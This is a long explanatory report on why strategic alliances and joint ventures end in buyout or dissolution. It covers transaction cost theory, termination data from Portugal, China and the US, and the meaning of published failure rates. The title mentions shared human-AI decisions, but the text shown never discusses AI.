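# Why strategic alliances and joint ventures end in takeover or dissolution, and whether shared human-AI decisions face similar pressures

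## What are alliances and joint ventures, and what would count as drift?

A strategic alliance is a lasting agreement in which independent firms pool some of their resources or activities. A joint venture is an alliance in which two or more firms own a separate company together. Airlines form an alliance when they coordinate their routes but still compete elsewhere. General Motors and Toyota formed a joint venture in the 1980s when they founded a company to build cars. Economists call both arrangements hybrids because they fall between buying something on a market and doing the whole job inside one firm.

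Many hybrids end with one partner buying the other out or with both partners leaving. Some economists have inferred that shared arrangements are unstable and tend to move toward single ownership or separation. In this report, "drift" means that supposed tendency. Whether it exists depends a good deal on what counts as a hybrid and what counts as its end.

### A power plant and a coal mine

The economist Oliver Hart illustrates the alternatives with a power plant built next to a coal mine to burn its coal. In a market exchange, the plant's managers buy coal at the going price, from this mine or any other. Each side can adjust without asking anyone's permission. If the price rises, for example, the plant's managers can buy less or look elsewhere.

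Hierarchy is organisation inside one firm, where a single authority can settle disputes by order. If the plant's owner buys the mine, the head of the combined firm can tell both sets of managers what to do, and their disputes no longer go to court. Oliver Williamson (2009), the economist who did most to develop this way of comparing forms of organisation, called the firm "its own final court of ultimate appeal" in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*.

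A hybrid lies between the two. The parties stay independent but are bound by more than a simple sale. The plant and the mine might keep separate owners, for example, but plan their output together, share a loading yard and refer disagreements to an arbitrator. *Hybrids*, Claude Ménard's 2021 review of the research, offers a test based on how the parties adapt to surprises. Partners in a hybrid have to agree on a response, whereas traders on a market can act unilaterally and the head of a firm can give orders.

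Ménard also puts the idea in symbols, with firm 1 holding assets A and a, and firm 2 holding B and b. The capital letters stand for each firm's core business (here the generators and the coal seams), which each firm continues to control and profit from alone. The small letters stand for assets that earn money only when combined, so π<sub>a</sub> = π<sub>b</sub> = 0 when they are separate. For example, the plant might own a strip of flat land by the railway, and the mine might own coal-washing equipment with nowhere to put it. Both firms therefore gain by pooling a and b, but each still has reason to keep its core business to itself.

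Firms can pool resources with or without shared equity. In a contractual alliance, the plant and the mine would sign an agreement about the washing yard and perhaps appoint a joint committee to run it. In an equity joint venture, they would found a washing company, divide its shares and both sit on its board. In Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, Bruce Kogut, a management scholar who did some of the early statistical work on these ventures, defines a joint venture as firms pooling "a portion of their resources within a common legal organization".

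Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's *Strategic alliances* (2008), which draws on detailed discussions with practitioners, describes a wide range of arrangements, from unstructured collaborations, through consortia and joint ventures that place a new governing body on top of existing firms, to deals that redraw the firms' boundaries. Equity is a poor guide to how closely the partners work together. Ménard places airline alliances, which often rest on contracts, beside research joint ventures at the end of the range nearest to the integrated firm.

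The border between hybrids and markets is less settled. Ménard reserves the word hybrid for partners who pool resources and the right to decide about them, so two firms that trade for years without pooling anything are still in a market relationship. According to Ménard, Williamson originally described hybrids by their type of contract, which allows for surprises, tolerates small misalignments, requires a party that wants a change to disclose its reasons, and provides for arbitration. A thirty-year coal contract with those clauses fits Williamson's description but may not fit Ménard's.

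### Contracts and dependence

Suppose the plant and the mine sign such a contract for a fixed tonnage at a fixed price. Ten years later, a new emissions rule makes the coal unusable without extra washing, and nobody thought to specify who would pay for it. The contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not cover every situation that may arise. Williamson holds that all complex contracts are incomplete because the people who write them have limited foresight. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a background note on Hart's award, reports his conclusion that where a contract cannot specify what the parties should do, it must specify who decides when they disagree. Inside one firm the owner decides, whereas the partners in a hybrid have usually divided that right between them.

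Opportunism is self-interested conduct that breaks the spirit of an agreement, often by exploiting what the other side cannot check. The mine's manager might, for instance, exaggerate the cost of washing. Williamson thinks most people do what they promised most of the time, and he expects trouble mainly when an unforeseen event raises the stakes. The risk also extends beyond suppliers and customers. Hart (2018) replaces the power plant with a financial investor and finds a similar problem, since the mine's manager can pay himself a large salary or reinvest the profits instead of repaying the investor.

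Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it serves. A power plant's boilers, built beside a mine and designed for its coal, are highly specific, while a lorry is hardly specific at all. Before building the plant, its owner could choose among many suppliers. Afterwards, the plant and the mine are each other's only convenient trading partners.

Hold-up means using a partner's dependence to demand better terms after the partner has invested. When the emissions rule arrives, the mine's owner can ask for much more than the washing costs because the boilers cannot be moved. The plant's owner can do the same to the mine's owner if the mine has no other buyer within reach. Buying the mine would end the plant's dependence, but Hart says in an interview, UBS's *Oliver S. Hart*, that the mine's former owner then loses power and the new owner can take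 advantage of him.

### The ways an alliance can end

An alliance terminates when it stops operating in its shared form. In integration, one kind of termination, the whole activity comes under one owner, usually through a buyout, for example if the plant's owner buys the mine's half of the washing company. In dissolution, the partners close the arrangement or go back to separate dealings, for example if the two owners scrap the company and return to trading coal by the load.

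Researchers sometimes record a slightly different event, the departure of one particular firm. Konara, Stone and Mohr, in *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, list four exits that earlier studies mention. For a venture with two partners, these exits can be classified as follows.

| Event | Who controls the activity afterwards | Term |
|---|---|---|
| One partner buys the other's stake | The remaining partner | Integration |
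| Both partners sell to a single outside firm | The outside firm | Termination by sale to an outsider |
| The partners liquidate the venture | Nobody, or each partner separately | Dissolution |
| One partner sells its stake to a third party | The remaining partner and the newcomer | No termination: the shared form survives |

When one firm sells its stake in a joint venture to a third party, the venture continues, but a study that tracks the departing firm will count an exit. Konara and colleagues tracked the foreign parents of 459 ventures in China, so their divestment category can include ventures that continued under other owners. This design suits their question of how foreign firms leave, but treating every divestment as the end of a venture would overstate how many ventures ended.

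None of these endings is in itself a failure. Kogut interprets a buyout mainly as one partner buying the venture because it values it more than the other does. His example is the power-generation venture between Asea Brown Boveri (ABB), a Swiss-Swedish engineering group, and the American company Westinghouse. The contract gave ABB an option to buy the venture and Westinghouse an option to sell. Kogut interpreted this arrangement as a gradual exit by Westinghouse, in which case a buyout would have been part of the plan.

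He judges dissolution more harshly, treating it as a business failure that can also reflect a fundamental conflict between the partners. But partners also dissolve ventures that have succeeded. Raghunath (1998), in *Joint ventures*, distinguishes ventures that partners end because the expected benefits never came from those they end because the benefits came and the venture is no longer needed. For example, two drug companies might close a joint laboratory after finishing the one project they built it for.

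The effect on the parent firms also varies. The dissertation *Joint venture ownership changes and parent firm performance* used an event study, which measures how share prices move around an announcement, and found that termination often hurts the parents but can raise their value in some well-defined circumstances. Buyouts and other endings also have different causes, which a single termination rate does not separate. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) studied electronics ventures and separated acquisitions by a partner from the endings it classed as failures. The two had different predictors, as Konara and colleagues note. Survival alone doesn't show that a venture is doing well, since partners may keep a poor one going because leaving would cost them more.

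### Three claims inside the claim of drift

To hold that hybrids drift is to hold three things at once, and each needs its own evidence:

- The frequency claim: hybrids end often.
- The destination claim: when they end, they end at one of the two poles, market or hierarchy, rather than in another hybrid.
- The causal claim: something in the shared form itself makes them end this way.

The claim that joint ventures often end in takeover or dissolution needs a comparison, because businesses of every kind close or change hands. A high rate of endings among joint ventures is weak evidence about hybrids unless wholly owned subsidiaries of similar age, in similar industries and countries, last longer. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the share of ventures running at the start of a period that end during it. Unlike a simple average of completed lifespans, it includes ventures that are still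 running.

Testing the destination claim requires following the activity after the alliance ends. If a large share of former joint ventures became licensing agreements, contractual alliances or new ventures with a different partner, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Many datasets cannot show whether this happened. *International Expansion Through Sequential Investment*, a study of 168 joint ventures and minority shareholdings in biotechnology, compares acquisition of the partner, dissolution and continued equity collaboration. Partners who gave up their shares but continued under a licence fit none of these categories well, and a researcher would presumably classify such cases as dissolutions.

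Disagreement over what counts as a hybrid also makes drift harder to identify. Suppose the plant and the mine close their washing company but keep a long-term coal contract with an arbitration clause. They have moved to another hybrid by Williamson's description, but back to the market by Ménard's. Ménard leaves open the wider question of whether "plural forms" are a step toward outsourcing or full integration. In a plural form, a firm might do part of an activity in-house and part through contracts with other firms. He finds only limited answers in the research so far.

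Even if hybrids ended often and always at the poles, sharing need not be the reason. Demand may collapse, or a parent may change its strategy. Governments sometimes require foreign investors to take a local partner, and a buyout may follow because the requirement has been lifted. Selection may also play a part, since Ménard lists uncertainty among the main reasons firms choose a hybrid, and uncertain projects would presumably end early under any form of ownership. Some partners plan the end from the start. ABB and Westinghouse wrote the exit into their venture's contract, so a buyout would fit the destination claim but lend little support to the causal claim.

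A fair test of the causal claim would compare similar projects, some shared and some under one owner, that faced the same shocks. Without that comparison, researchers can check whether arrangements end more often when they have features that only shared arrangements can have. Park and Russo found that ventures were significantly less likely to survive when the partners competed outside the agreement. This is evidence for a cause inside the relationship, but because only some partners compete, it does not show that sharing itself is a flaw. Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, tried to separate the steadying influence of reciprocity and long relationships from industry conditions that may set partners against each other. If such features made no difference after accounting for industry and project type, the causal claim would be in serious doubt.

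Ménard observes that, unlike a division of a firm, a member of any hybrid can always decide on its own to leave, though it loses something by leaving. This explains how a hybrid can end, but not why a partner would want to end it. To explain that, theorists have focused mainly on hold-up, whereas the practitioners who spoke to Baker and colleagues put more weight on spillovers, the effects of a joint activity on each partner's other business.

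### The life of one alliance and the number of alliances

All of this concerns what happens to a given alliance, not whether hybrids are becoming rarer in an economy. If firms form N alliances a year and each lasts L years on average, the number in existence settles at N × L. For example, if firms form 1,000 a year and each lasts five years, 5,000 exist at any time. If the average life then falls to four years while firms form 1,500 a year, the total eventually rises to 6,000, even though the typical alliance is shorter-lived. The total can also fall while alliances last longer, if firms form few enough new ones.

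Williamson conflated the two questions when he changed his mind. In 1975, as Ménard recounts, he considered intermediate forms "unstable" and "transitory". By 1985 he thought transactions in the middle range were "much more common" than he had supposed. *Hybrid Modes of Organization*, Ménard's earlier handbook chapter, goes further and states that hybrids have multiplied because people see them as efficient for knowledge-based work and for reducing the hazards of contracting. These observations are evidence against the middle form disappearing from the economy, but each alliance could still be short-lived.

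## How often do alliances and joint ventures end, and in what way?

Consultants and academics often state that between 50% and 70% of alliances fail. Most of these figures measure whether an alliance met its partners' expectations, not whether it ended, so they are not strong evidence that hybrids end often.

### What the failure rates count

The best documented of these figures is 54.7%, which Harrigan (1988) calculated in *Strategic Alliances and Partner Asymmetries* from 895 alliances in 23 industries between 1924 and 1985. According to Nilsson (1995), in *Strategic Alliances: Optimistic Fiction or Negative Fact?*, Harrigan counted an alliance as a success only if all its sponsors judged it to be one, so 54.7% is the share that disappointed at least one sponsor. It does not measure how many of those alliances had ended. The rate was higher, at 77%, where the venture's business was unrelated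 to that of either sponsor, but only about 56 alliances were in that group.

Cui and Kumar (2011), in *Termination of related and unrelated joint ventures*, cite Harrigan for "estimated termination rates in the vicinity of 50%". They seem to have treated her share of disappointed sponsors as the share of ventures that ended. Park and Ungson (2001), in *Interfirm Rivalry and Managerial Complexity*, write that more than half of strategic alliances fail. They credit earlier empirical research, since their own paper is theoretical and contains no new count. Harrigan is among their references, so their figure may partly repeat her 54.7%.

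The top of the range comes from *Simple Rules for Making Alliances Work* (Hughes and Weiss, 2007), which opens with a failure rate of 60% to 70%. Hughes and Weiss attribute this rate to unnamed studies and do not define failure there. They also surveyed 93 companies, but they use that research to compare ways of managing alliances and do not present the failure rate as one of its results.

In *The State of Alliance Management*, based on answers from 183 alliance and account managers in 2021 and 2022, the consultancy BDO reports that failure rates have stayed roughly constant since 1996. Ankura's *Why Joint Ventures Fail*, BCG's *Joint Ventures Challenges and Opportunities* and McKinsey's *Joint ventures on the rise* each use a different measure of results.

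| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harrigan | 54.7% | Alliances that at least one sponsor did not judge a success |
| Hughes and Weiss | 60% to 70% | "Failure", without a definition |
| BDO | More than half | Partnerships that did not fully achieve their objectives |
| Ankura | 49% | Joint ventures that missed the strategic or financial objectives of at least one partner |
| BCG | About 90% | Joint ventures that delivered less value than expected |
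| McKinsey | More than half | Joint ventures that met or exceeded the expectations of at least one parent |

McKinsey's and Ankura's figures could both be true of the same ventures, although McKinsey's is much more favorable. Suppose that out of 100 ventures, 45 satisfy both parents, 35 satisfy only one and 20 satisfy neither. A consultant could truthfully report an 80% success rate by counting the ventures that satisfied at least one parent, or a 55% failure rate by counting those that disappointed at least one.

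Published case studies are no more reliable, and probably err in the other direction by overstating success. Nilsson read 121 articles with "strategic alliance" in the title and found more than four successful examples for every unsuccessful one. He suggests this is partly because firms don't like to publicise a failed partnership.

### The hazard rate

A count of endings also needs a time window. Ankura's *Joint Venture Exits* (2022) assumes that all joint ventures end. If so, the termination rate will reach 100% over a long enough window. The hazard rate avoids this problem because it measures endings per period among the ventures still running.

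Suppose a researcher follows 100 ventures. In the first year 10 end, so the hazard rate is 10/100, or 10%. In the second year 9 of the remaining 90 end, which is again 10%. Of the 81 still running, 21 started too recently to have had a third year, so the researcher leaves them out of the next calculation. If 6 of the other 60 end, the third year's rate is also 10%. Statisticians call the 21 ventures "censored" because the researcher knows they lasted at least two years, but not how long they will last.

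The share of ventures that survive to year t is the product of the yearly survival rates:

S(t) = (1 − h<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − h<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − h<sub>t</sub>)

In the example, S(3) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, so 27% have ended after three years. Dividing the 25 observed endings by the original 100 ventures would give 25%, which is too low because 21 ventures never had the chance to end in their third year.

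If the hazard rate stays constant at h, the formula simplifies to (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>. At 8% a year, about half the ventures have ended after eight years, since 0.92<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.51. At 10% a year, about 65% have ended after ten years, but a rate of 23% over four years or 5% over twenty also gives a total of about 65%. The same total is therefore compatible with both very short-lived and quite durable ventures.

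Ankura reports in one article that over 30% of joint ventures end within five years, and in the other that the median life is ten years. By the same arithmetic, both figures correspond to a hazard rate of about 7% a year. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Partner Relations in Joint Ventures* gives an average life of six years, which would mean about 17% a year if the rate were constant. The method could explain part of the gap if the six-year average counts only ventures that have already ended.

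### Kogut's study of American ventures

Bruce Kogut studied 92 manufacturing joint ventures in the United States to find out which conditions made a venture end sooner. He used a hazard rate model, which he compares in Chief Executive to the models medical researchers use to estimate how much smoking raises the risk of cancer. He analysed acquisitions separately from dissolutions, and his acquisitions include both integration by a partner and sale to an outside firm.

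He found that acquisitions were more likely in industries that had few competitors or grew unexpectedly. In an industry dominated by a few firms, a company may be unable to continue alone but unwilling to leave at once, and a joint venture gives it a middle course. When such a venture ends in a mature industry, the industry is also better off if one partner buys the venture than if the partners split and both build new plants. Unexpected growth presumably leads to acquisitions by making the venture worth more to one partner than it was when the partners agreed to share it.

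Kogut's 1991 paper, as summarized in *The Instability of Joint Ventures* (Mata and Portugal, 2010), found that an unexpected slump did not make dissolution more likely. This suggests that market conditions do not explain every kind of ending. Dissolution depended more on the relationship between the partners. Ventures were less likely to dissolve if the partners had other business agreements with each other, and Kogut's explanation is that a break-up could damage those agreements.

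Konara and colleagues report that in Kogut's 1989 paper, licences and other joint ventures between the partners lowered the hazard rate, but supply agreements had no effect. This fits Kogut's explanation only if a supply agreement is a weaker deterrent, perhaps because a firm can replace a supplier more easily than a licensor.

Kogut also found, in a 1988 paper summarised by Konara and colleagues, that ventures were least stable in their fifth and sixth years. The sample is too small to show precisely when the risk peaks, because it began with only 92 ventures and one extra ending changes a year's rate by at least one percentage point.

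### Two thousand ventures in Portugal

José Mata and Pedro Portugal studied a sample more than twenty times as large. They used a yearly government survey of every firm with paid employees to identify 2,234 international joint ventures formed in Portugal between 1983 and 1999. They counted a firm as a joint venture if non-residents held between 10% and 90% of its equity. They counted the venture as ended if the firm disappeared from the survey for at least two years or if the foreign share moved outside that range.

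The sample therefore includes many small businesses that would never appear in a database of corporate deals. The typical venture had about 14 employees. The survey records only the share that non-residents hold, so a guesthouse with a part-owner living abroad would presumably count.

These ventures ended quickly. The table gives the survival rates that Mata and Portugal report, and the hazard rates that follow from them.

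| Year | Still joint ventures at the end of the year | Ended during the year, as a share of those running at its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 4 | 41% | 15% |
| 5 | 34% | 17% |
| 6 | 28% | 18% |
| 7 | 24% | 14% |
| 8 | 21% | 13% |
| 9 | 18% | 14% |
| 10 | 16% | 11% |
| 11 | 13% | 19% |
| 12 | 10% | 23% |
| 13 | 8% | 20% |

A quarter of the ventures ended within their first year, and more than half had ended after three years. The hazard rate then falls gradually until about the tenth year, when it starts to rise again. The last few rates are rough because few ventures lasted that long and rounding matters more when survival rates are small.

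The pattern also depended on how the ventures ended. The risk of closure fell in the early years, levelled off and rose toward the end of the period. The risk that the Portuguese partner would take full ownership stayed about the same throughout. The risk that the foreign partner would do so dropped sharply after the first year, then rose slowly for several years and then steeply.

The observed hazard rate can fall even when no firm becomes safer, so a falling rate does not necessarily show that partners learn to get along. Mata and Portugal give an example of 160 firms, of which 80 have a 50% chance of ending each year and 80 have no chance of ending. In the first year 40 firms end, so the observed hazard rate is 40/160, or 25%. In the second year 20 of the remaining 120 end, or 16.7%, and in the third year the rate would be 10/100, or 10%. The rate falls because the fragile firms leave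 first, so safe firms make up a growing share of the survivors.

Some joint ventures may be safe from a particular ending. For example, a water company in trouble is more likely to change owners than to close, because people will still need water. Legal limits may also prevent a foreign partner from taking full ownership. Mata and Portugal allowed for this by splitting the ventures into a share p that was exposed to a given ending and a share 1 − p that was not. The proportion of all ventures that avoid that ending up to year t is (1 − p) + p × S(t), where S(t) is the survival rate among the exposed ventures.

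The estimated share of ventures that would never close was about 36%, and the share that would never come under full foreign ownership was also about 36%. The estimated share that the Portuguese partner would never buy was zero, so every venture was at risk of ending in at least that way.

With this correction, the hazard rate for closure started to rise after five years and the rate for foreign takeover after six. Without it, the rises started at nine years for closure and eight for takeover, and the statistical evidence for them was only marginal. Mata and Portugal point out that mixing safe and fragile firms can make a hazard rate falsely appear to fall but never to rise, which makes the late increase harder to dismiss. Still, at most about 625 of the 2,234 ventures were running after six years, so the evidence for the increase comes from a minority. Park and Russo's *When Competition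 Eclipses Cooperation* found the reverse pattern in the electronics industry, with a failure rate that rose to a peak and then declined.

Mata and Portugal set out to test whether partners learn from each other and leave, or come to trust each other and stay, and they concluded in favour of the first explanation. But their survey measured only ownership and time, not learning or trust. As they note, a foreign firm that came for a temporary opportunity, such as low wages, would also become more likely to leave over time.

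Closure was less likely for joint ventures that were larger, had more graduates on the staff or had grown out of an existing firm. Mata and Portugal note that the same kinds of factor predict the closure of firms in general.

Partners with larger stakes were more likely to buy out the other side. When the foreign partner holds 70% of a venture rather than 30%, the estimates imply that it is about 70% more likely to buy the rest in a given year, and that the Portuguese partner is about a third less likely to do so. Full foreign ownership was also between seven and eight times as likely if the firm had been wholly foreign-owned before it became a joint venture. In those cases the takeover mostly restored an earlier arrangement. Mata and Portugal (2015), in *The Termination of International Joint Ventures*, confirmed the main pattern and found that a partner that had increased its share since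 the start was more likely to end up with the whole firm.

### Foreign parents in China

The study of 459 joint ventures in China gives a very different impression of how long they last. Konara and colleagues found that 110 of them (24%) had ended for the foreign parent, which had bought the venture in 48 cases and divested it in 62. The ventures contributed 5,379 yearly observations, so foreign parents bought or divested only about 2% of them a year.

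The 24% rate is almost certainly too low for Chinese joint ventures as a whole. Konara and colleagues drew 2,000 ventures at random from a database of announced deals and searched news reports to find out what happened to them. They excluded 61 ventures that already had a dissolution date in the database. Including all 61 would raise the rate to 33% (171 of 520). They also excluded 14 cases in which the foreign firm divested its venture but set up a wholly owned business in the same sector within a year. Both exclusions suit a study of what leads a parent to buy or sell, but they make the 24% unsuitable as an estimate of how often ventures end.

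The figures on the timing of the two exits are more reliable. Fourteen parents divested in the first year, and none bought the venture that early. More than half of the divestments had happened by the fourth year, but purchases took until the seventh to reach half their total. Parents that left early seem mostly to have been correcting a mistake, while those that wanted the whole venture usually waited.

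Konara and colleagues expected a fall in China's political, economic and financial risk to encourage purchases and discourage divestments. Purchases did become more likely, but divestments became less likely only from the second year of a venture's life. Each additional partner raised the yearly chance of a purchase by about half, but had no clear effect on divestment. Foreign parents in the Fortune Global 500 were about three times as likely as others to buy the venture, and a little over half as likely to sell. A model that counted purchases and divestments together as "termination" would have partly cancelled out these opposite effects.

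Converted to a yearly rate, the published figures differ by a factor of almost ten.

| Source | Published figure | Constant yearly rate that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mata and Portugal | 34% still joint ventures after five years | 19% |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Average life of six years | 17% |
| Ankura | Median life of ten years | 7% |
| Konara and colleagues | 110 exits in 5,379 yearly observations | 2% |

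Much of this range probably comes from differences between the samples. The Portuguese survey includes small firms from their first year, when businesses of every kind are fragile. A deal database covers ventures large enough to announce, and a consultancy's data mostly cover ventures of companies that can afford consultants.

### The claim that 85% end in a purchase

MIT Sloan Management Review also states that 85% of joint ventures end with one of the original partners acquiring the venture. The article gives no reference for this figure, and its notes on success and failure, which cite work on how to define those terms, don't show who counted the acquisitions, in which industries, or over what period. Ankura puts the share acquired by a partner at 65%, and says the other 35% were dissolved, unwound, sold to a third party or taken public.

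The Chinese study provides a rough check on the 85% figure and Ankura's 65%. The foreign parent was the buyer in 48 of the 110 exits, or 44%. Some of the other 62 exits, which were divestments, may have been sales to the Chinese partner, which would also count as integration. About 46 of them would have to have been such sales to reach 85%, and about 24 to reach 65%. Konara and colleagues had no information on the buyers, so neither figure can be ruled out, but 85% is less likely.

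The takeover rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all ventures or only from those that have ended. If half of a group of ventures have ended after ten years, and a partner bought the venture in 85% of those cases, then 42.5% of the ventures in the group are now wholly owned by one of their partners. A reader told that "85% of joint ventures end in a takeover" could think that partners had bought 85% of the whole group.

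### Compared with what?

The most direct comparison of joint ventures with wholly owned subsidiaries is a 1998 study by Jean-François Hennart, Dong-Jae Kim and Ming Zeng of the American manufacturing affiliates of Japanese companies. According to Konara and colleagues, the Japanese firms were more likely to end their stakes in the joint ventures than in the subsidiaries.

According to Mata and Portugal, the factors that Hennart, Kim and Zeng tested explained why firms sold their stakes but not why they liquidated affiliates. The Portuguese results were similar. Whether a business closed was related to its size and origins, while whether it was bought was related to how its shares were divided. A joint venture seems more likely than a subsidiary to change owners, but not necessarily more likely to fail as a business. One reason is that the other partner is a ready buyer who already knows the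 venture well.

Benjamin Gomes-Casseres raised the question of how joint ventures compare with other business units in 1987. Cui and Kumar cite him, along with Hennart, Kim and Zeng, for the finding that risk and uncertainty affect joint ventures about as much as other business units. If so, a market crisis is not especially dangerous to joint ventures. However, the finding concerns only sensitivity to shocks, and joint ventures could still end more often than other units in calm conditions.

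Comparing joint ventures with other ways of entering a business gives less support to the idea of drift. Nilsson describes a study by Michael Porter, a strategy scholar at Harvard, of 33 large American companies that diversified between 1950 and 1986. Of the businesses they had entered by 1980, the companies had divested 44% of those they built themselves, 50% of their joint ventures and 74% of those they acquired. An acquired business has one owner from the outset, so shared ownership can't explain why so many acquisitions were divested.

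Joint ventures made up only 8% of Porter's cases, and some may have continued under other owners after a company divested its share. His figures also cover only moves into new industries, where a company is more likely to misjudge the business. But these limits would hardly explain a gap of 24 percentage points in favour of joint ventures.

BDO similarly compared alliances with internal research and found that, after accounting for companies' experience in managing alliances, projects failed no more often in alliances than in companies' own laboratories. Many drug development alliances, for example, fail because the compound does not work, and it would not have worked for a single owner either. The survey's respondents manage alliances for a living, so they may judge them generously, but more than half of the partnerships still fell short of their objectives by the survey's measure.

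In 2002 Hennart and Zeng compared ventures between Japanese and American firms with ventures between two Japanese firms. The mixed ventures were shorter-lived, but only because one partner more often sold its stake to the other. Liquidations and sales to third parties did not differ between the two groups. Both groups shared ownership, so something else must explain the extra buyouts, such as differences in culture or in what each partner contributed.

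### Frequency, destination and cause

The claim about frequency has the most support of the three claims that make up drift. Even at Ankura's moderate rate, half of all joint ventures end within ten years, and Hennart, Kim and Zeng found that joint stakes end more often than wholly owned ones. The evidence is weaker for contractual alliances. A joint venture has shares and a legal identity, so its end is recorded in a register. Two companies that let a contractual alliance lapse may leave no public record, and the rates for such alliances are mostly based on managers' opinions about results.

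These data make the claim that joint ventures end in takeover or dissolution look stronger than it is. Mata and Portugal could observe only closure, full domestic ownership and full foreign ownership. If a foreign partner cut its stake from 40% to 5% but kept licensing its technology to the firm, the venture would count as a domestic takeover. Konara and colleagues recorded whether the foreign parent sold, but not whether it kept a supply contract or a licence afterwards. The data show that many joint ventures end in sole ownership or closure, but not how many became another kind of hybrid.

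The causal claim has the least support. Venture closures are associated with much the same factors as closures of other firms, and purchases are more common where a market has grown or where one partner already owned most of the venture. The best evidence for a cause inside the relationship is Kogut's finding that partners who have other agreements with each other dissolve their ventures less often, which suggests that the risk depends on the partners' other ties and not on sharing alone.

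## Why does transaction cost theory expect the middle form to give way?

Transaction costs are the costs of making a deal work, such as writing a contract, checking that the other side keeps to it, and haggling when something unforeseen happens. Williamson's transaction cost economics holds that firms mostly choose the form of organisation that keeps these costs low. According to the theory, a hybrid gives way when a market or a single firm could do the same job more cheaply. Much of a hybrid's extra cost comes from the partners' need to agree, so the cause would lie within the hybrid itself.

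### Williamson's change of mind

Williamson's early view was that hybrids, the arrangements between markets and hierarchies, were unstable because he thought they were difficult to organise. The economist George Richardson argued in 1972 that firms use a continuum of such arrangements, but in 1975 Williamson concentrated on the choice between markets and hierarchies. As Ménard recounts in *Mechanisms of Governance*, Williamson replied that it was useful to focus on the differences between ordinary sales and hierarchy, and he considered intermediate contracts "ambiguous categories".

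Williamson revised that view in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He imagined lining up all transactions by how much independence the parties keep. Most might cluster at the two ends, as he had once believed, most might lie in the middle, or they might be spread roughly evenly. He rejected the middle pattern because standard goods and large firms are both plentiful, and settled on the even spread. He cited field research showing a lot of activity in the middle range, but he chose the even spread by elimination and didn't count transactions, so his change of mind is weak evidence of how common hybrids are.

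Williamson still thought hybrids could be unstable. In the same chapter he wrote that transactions with moderately specialised investments may "flee" to one of the extremes as uncertainty increases. For example, the owner of the power plant could refit the boilers to burn any coal and buy on the open market, or keep the specialised boilers and buy the mine. Williamson thought that partners could sometimes avoid both outcomes with a suitable contract, and he ended the chapter by asking why some of these transactions move to an extreme and what might stabilise them.

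Williamson gave hybrids a full place in the theory in his 1991 article *Comparative Economic Organization*. He distinguished markets, hybrids and hierarchies by how each is coordinated and how well each adapts to disturbances, meaning events that make the existing plan unsuitable. He compared their contract law, ways of adapting, administrative controls and strength of incentives. According to Ménard, Williamson placed hybrids between markets and hierarchies on all four.

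Yet he still cautioned in 1991 that many alliances may be "disequilibrium" forms, as Reuer and Ariño (2000) note in *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*. The term suggests that the partners have not yet settled on the arrangement that suits them. His mature position was therefore that a hybrid can be the best form for some transactions and a temporary one for others.

### The cost model

In the 1991 model, the cost of each form depends on asset specificity, written as k. When k is zero, the assets are just as useful elsewhere, so either side can easily replace the other. A market is then the cheapest form. A hierarchy is the most expensive, because it needs administrators and managers who don't keep their division's profits have less reason to cut costs. A hybrid needs some administration but leaves each partner its own profits, so its cost is in between.

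All three costs rise with k, but at different rates. The market's cost rises fastest because the parties increasingly have to bargain with someone they cannot replace. The hierarchy's cost rises slowest because one authority can settle disputes by order. Buying from outside also loses its economies of scale as k rises. A supplier of a partly specialised component can spread its costs over several customers, but if only one customer can use the component, that customer could make it just as cheaply.

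Suppose the costs are as follows (the numbers are invented):

- Market: 2 + 3k
- Hybrid: 4 + 1.5k
- Hierarchy: 8 + 0.5k

The market and the hybrid cost the same when 2 + 3k = 4 + 1.5k, which gives k = 1.33. The hybrid and the hierarchy cost the same when 4 + 1.5k = 8 + 0.5k, which gives k = 4. The hybrid is therefore cheapest for any k between 1.33 and 4.

| k | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy | Cheapest |
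|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | Market |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 9 | Hybrid |
| 3 | 11 | 8.5 | 9.5 | Hybrid |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 | Hybrid and hierarchy tie |
| 5 | 17 | 11.5 | 10.5 | Hierarchy |

A hybrid has a zone of its own only if it is cheaper than both market and hierarchy at the point where those two cost the same. In the example, that point is k = 2.4, where firms would switch from market to hierarchy if there were no hybrids. Market and hierarchy both cost 9.2 there, and the hybrid costs 7.6. Intermediate costs alone don't guarantee a middle zone. A hybrid costing 6 + 2k would also start between the other two and rise at an intermediate rate, but it would cost 10.8 at k = 2.4 and would never be the cheapest form.

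In a 2012 handbook chapter, Steven Tadelis and Williamson place hybrids near this crossover and explain their use there by credible commitments, which are arrangements that leave a partner worse off if it breaks a promise. Partners may agree to formal audits or private arbitration, for instance, or each may invest in something it would lose if the relationship ended. In the numerical example, a commitment that cut the hybrid's cost by 0.5 would widen its zone to between 1 and 4.5.

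The assumption that hybrids are intermediate in every respect is questionable. *What Are Hybrid Forms and How Can They Be Modeled?* (2007), a post on Organizations and Markets, a blog about the economics of firms, argues that there is no strong reason why an organisation's features should all move together. A franchise, for instance, might combine a shopkeeper's strong incentive to earn a profit with a head office's close control over the menu. Such a combination could cost much less or much more than the model implies. But the post accepts joint ventures as examples of truly intermediate forms, so the objection weakens the model's account of joint ventures less than its account of hybrids in general.

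### Why disturbances hurt hybrids most

Partners in a hybrid need each other's consent to adapt, whereas traders on a market and the head of a single firm do not. Because each partner keeps its own profits, neither has much reason to accept a change that mainly helps the other, such as paying to wash the coal. Since each can veto a change, they may fail to agree, and reaching an agreement can be slow and expensive even when they succeed.

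Williamson thinks the difficulty depends on what the partners want to change. Price changes are the hardest because one side gains what the other loses, and each may suspect the other of inventing a reason to ask. Quantity changes are easier. If the plant asks for less coal this month, the mine can usually believe that the plant needs less, because coal from elsewhere would not suit its boilers. When a cost is easy to verify, such as the price of the steel in a component, partners can also use a formula to adjust the price as that cost changes. Hybrids can therefore absorb many disturbances without a dispute.

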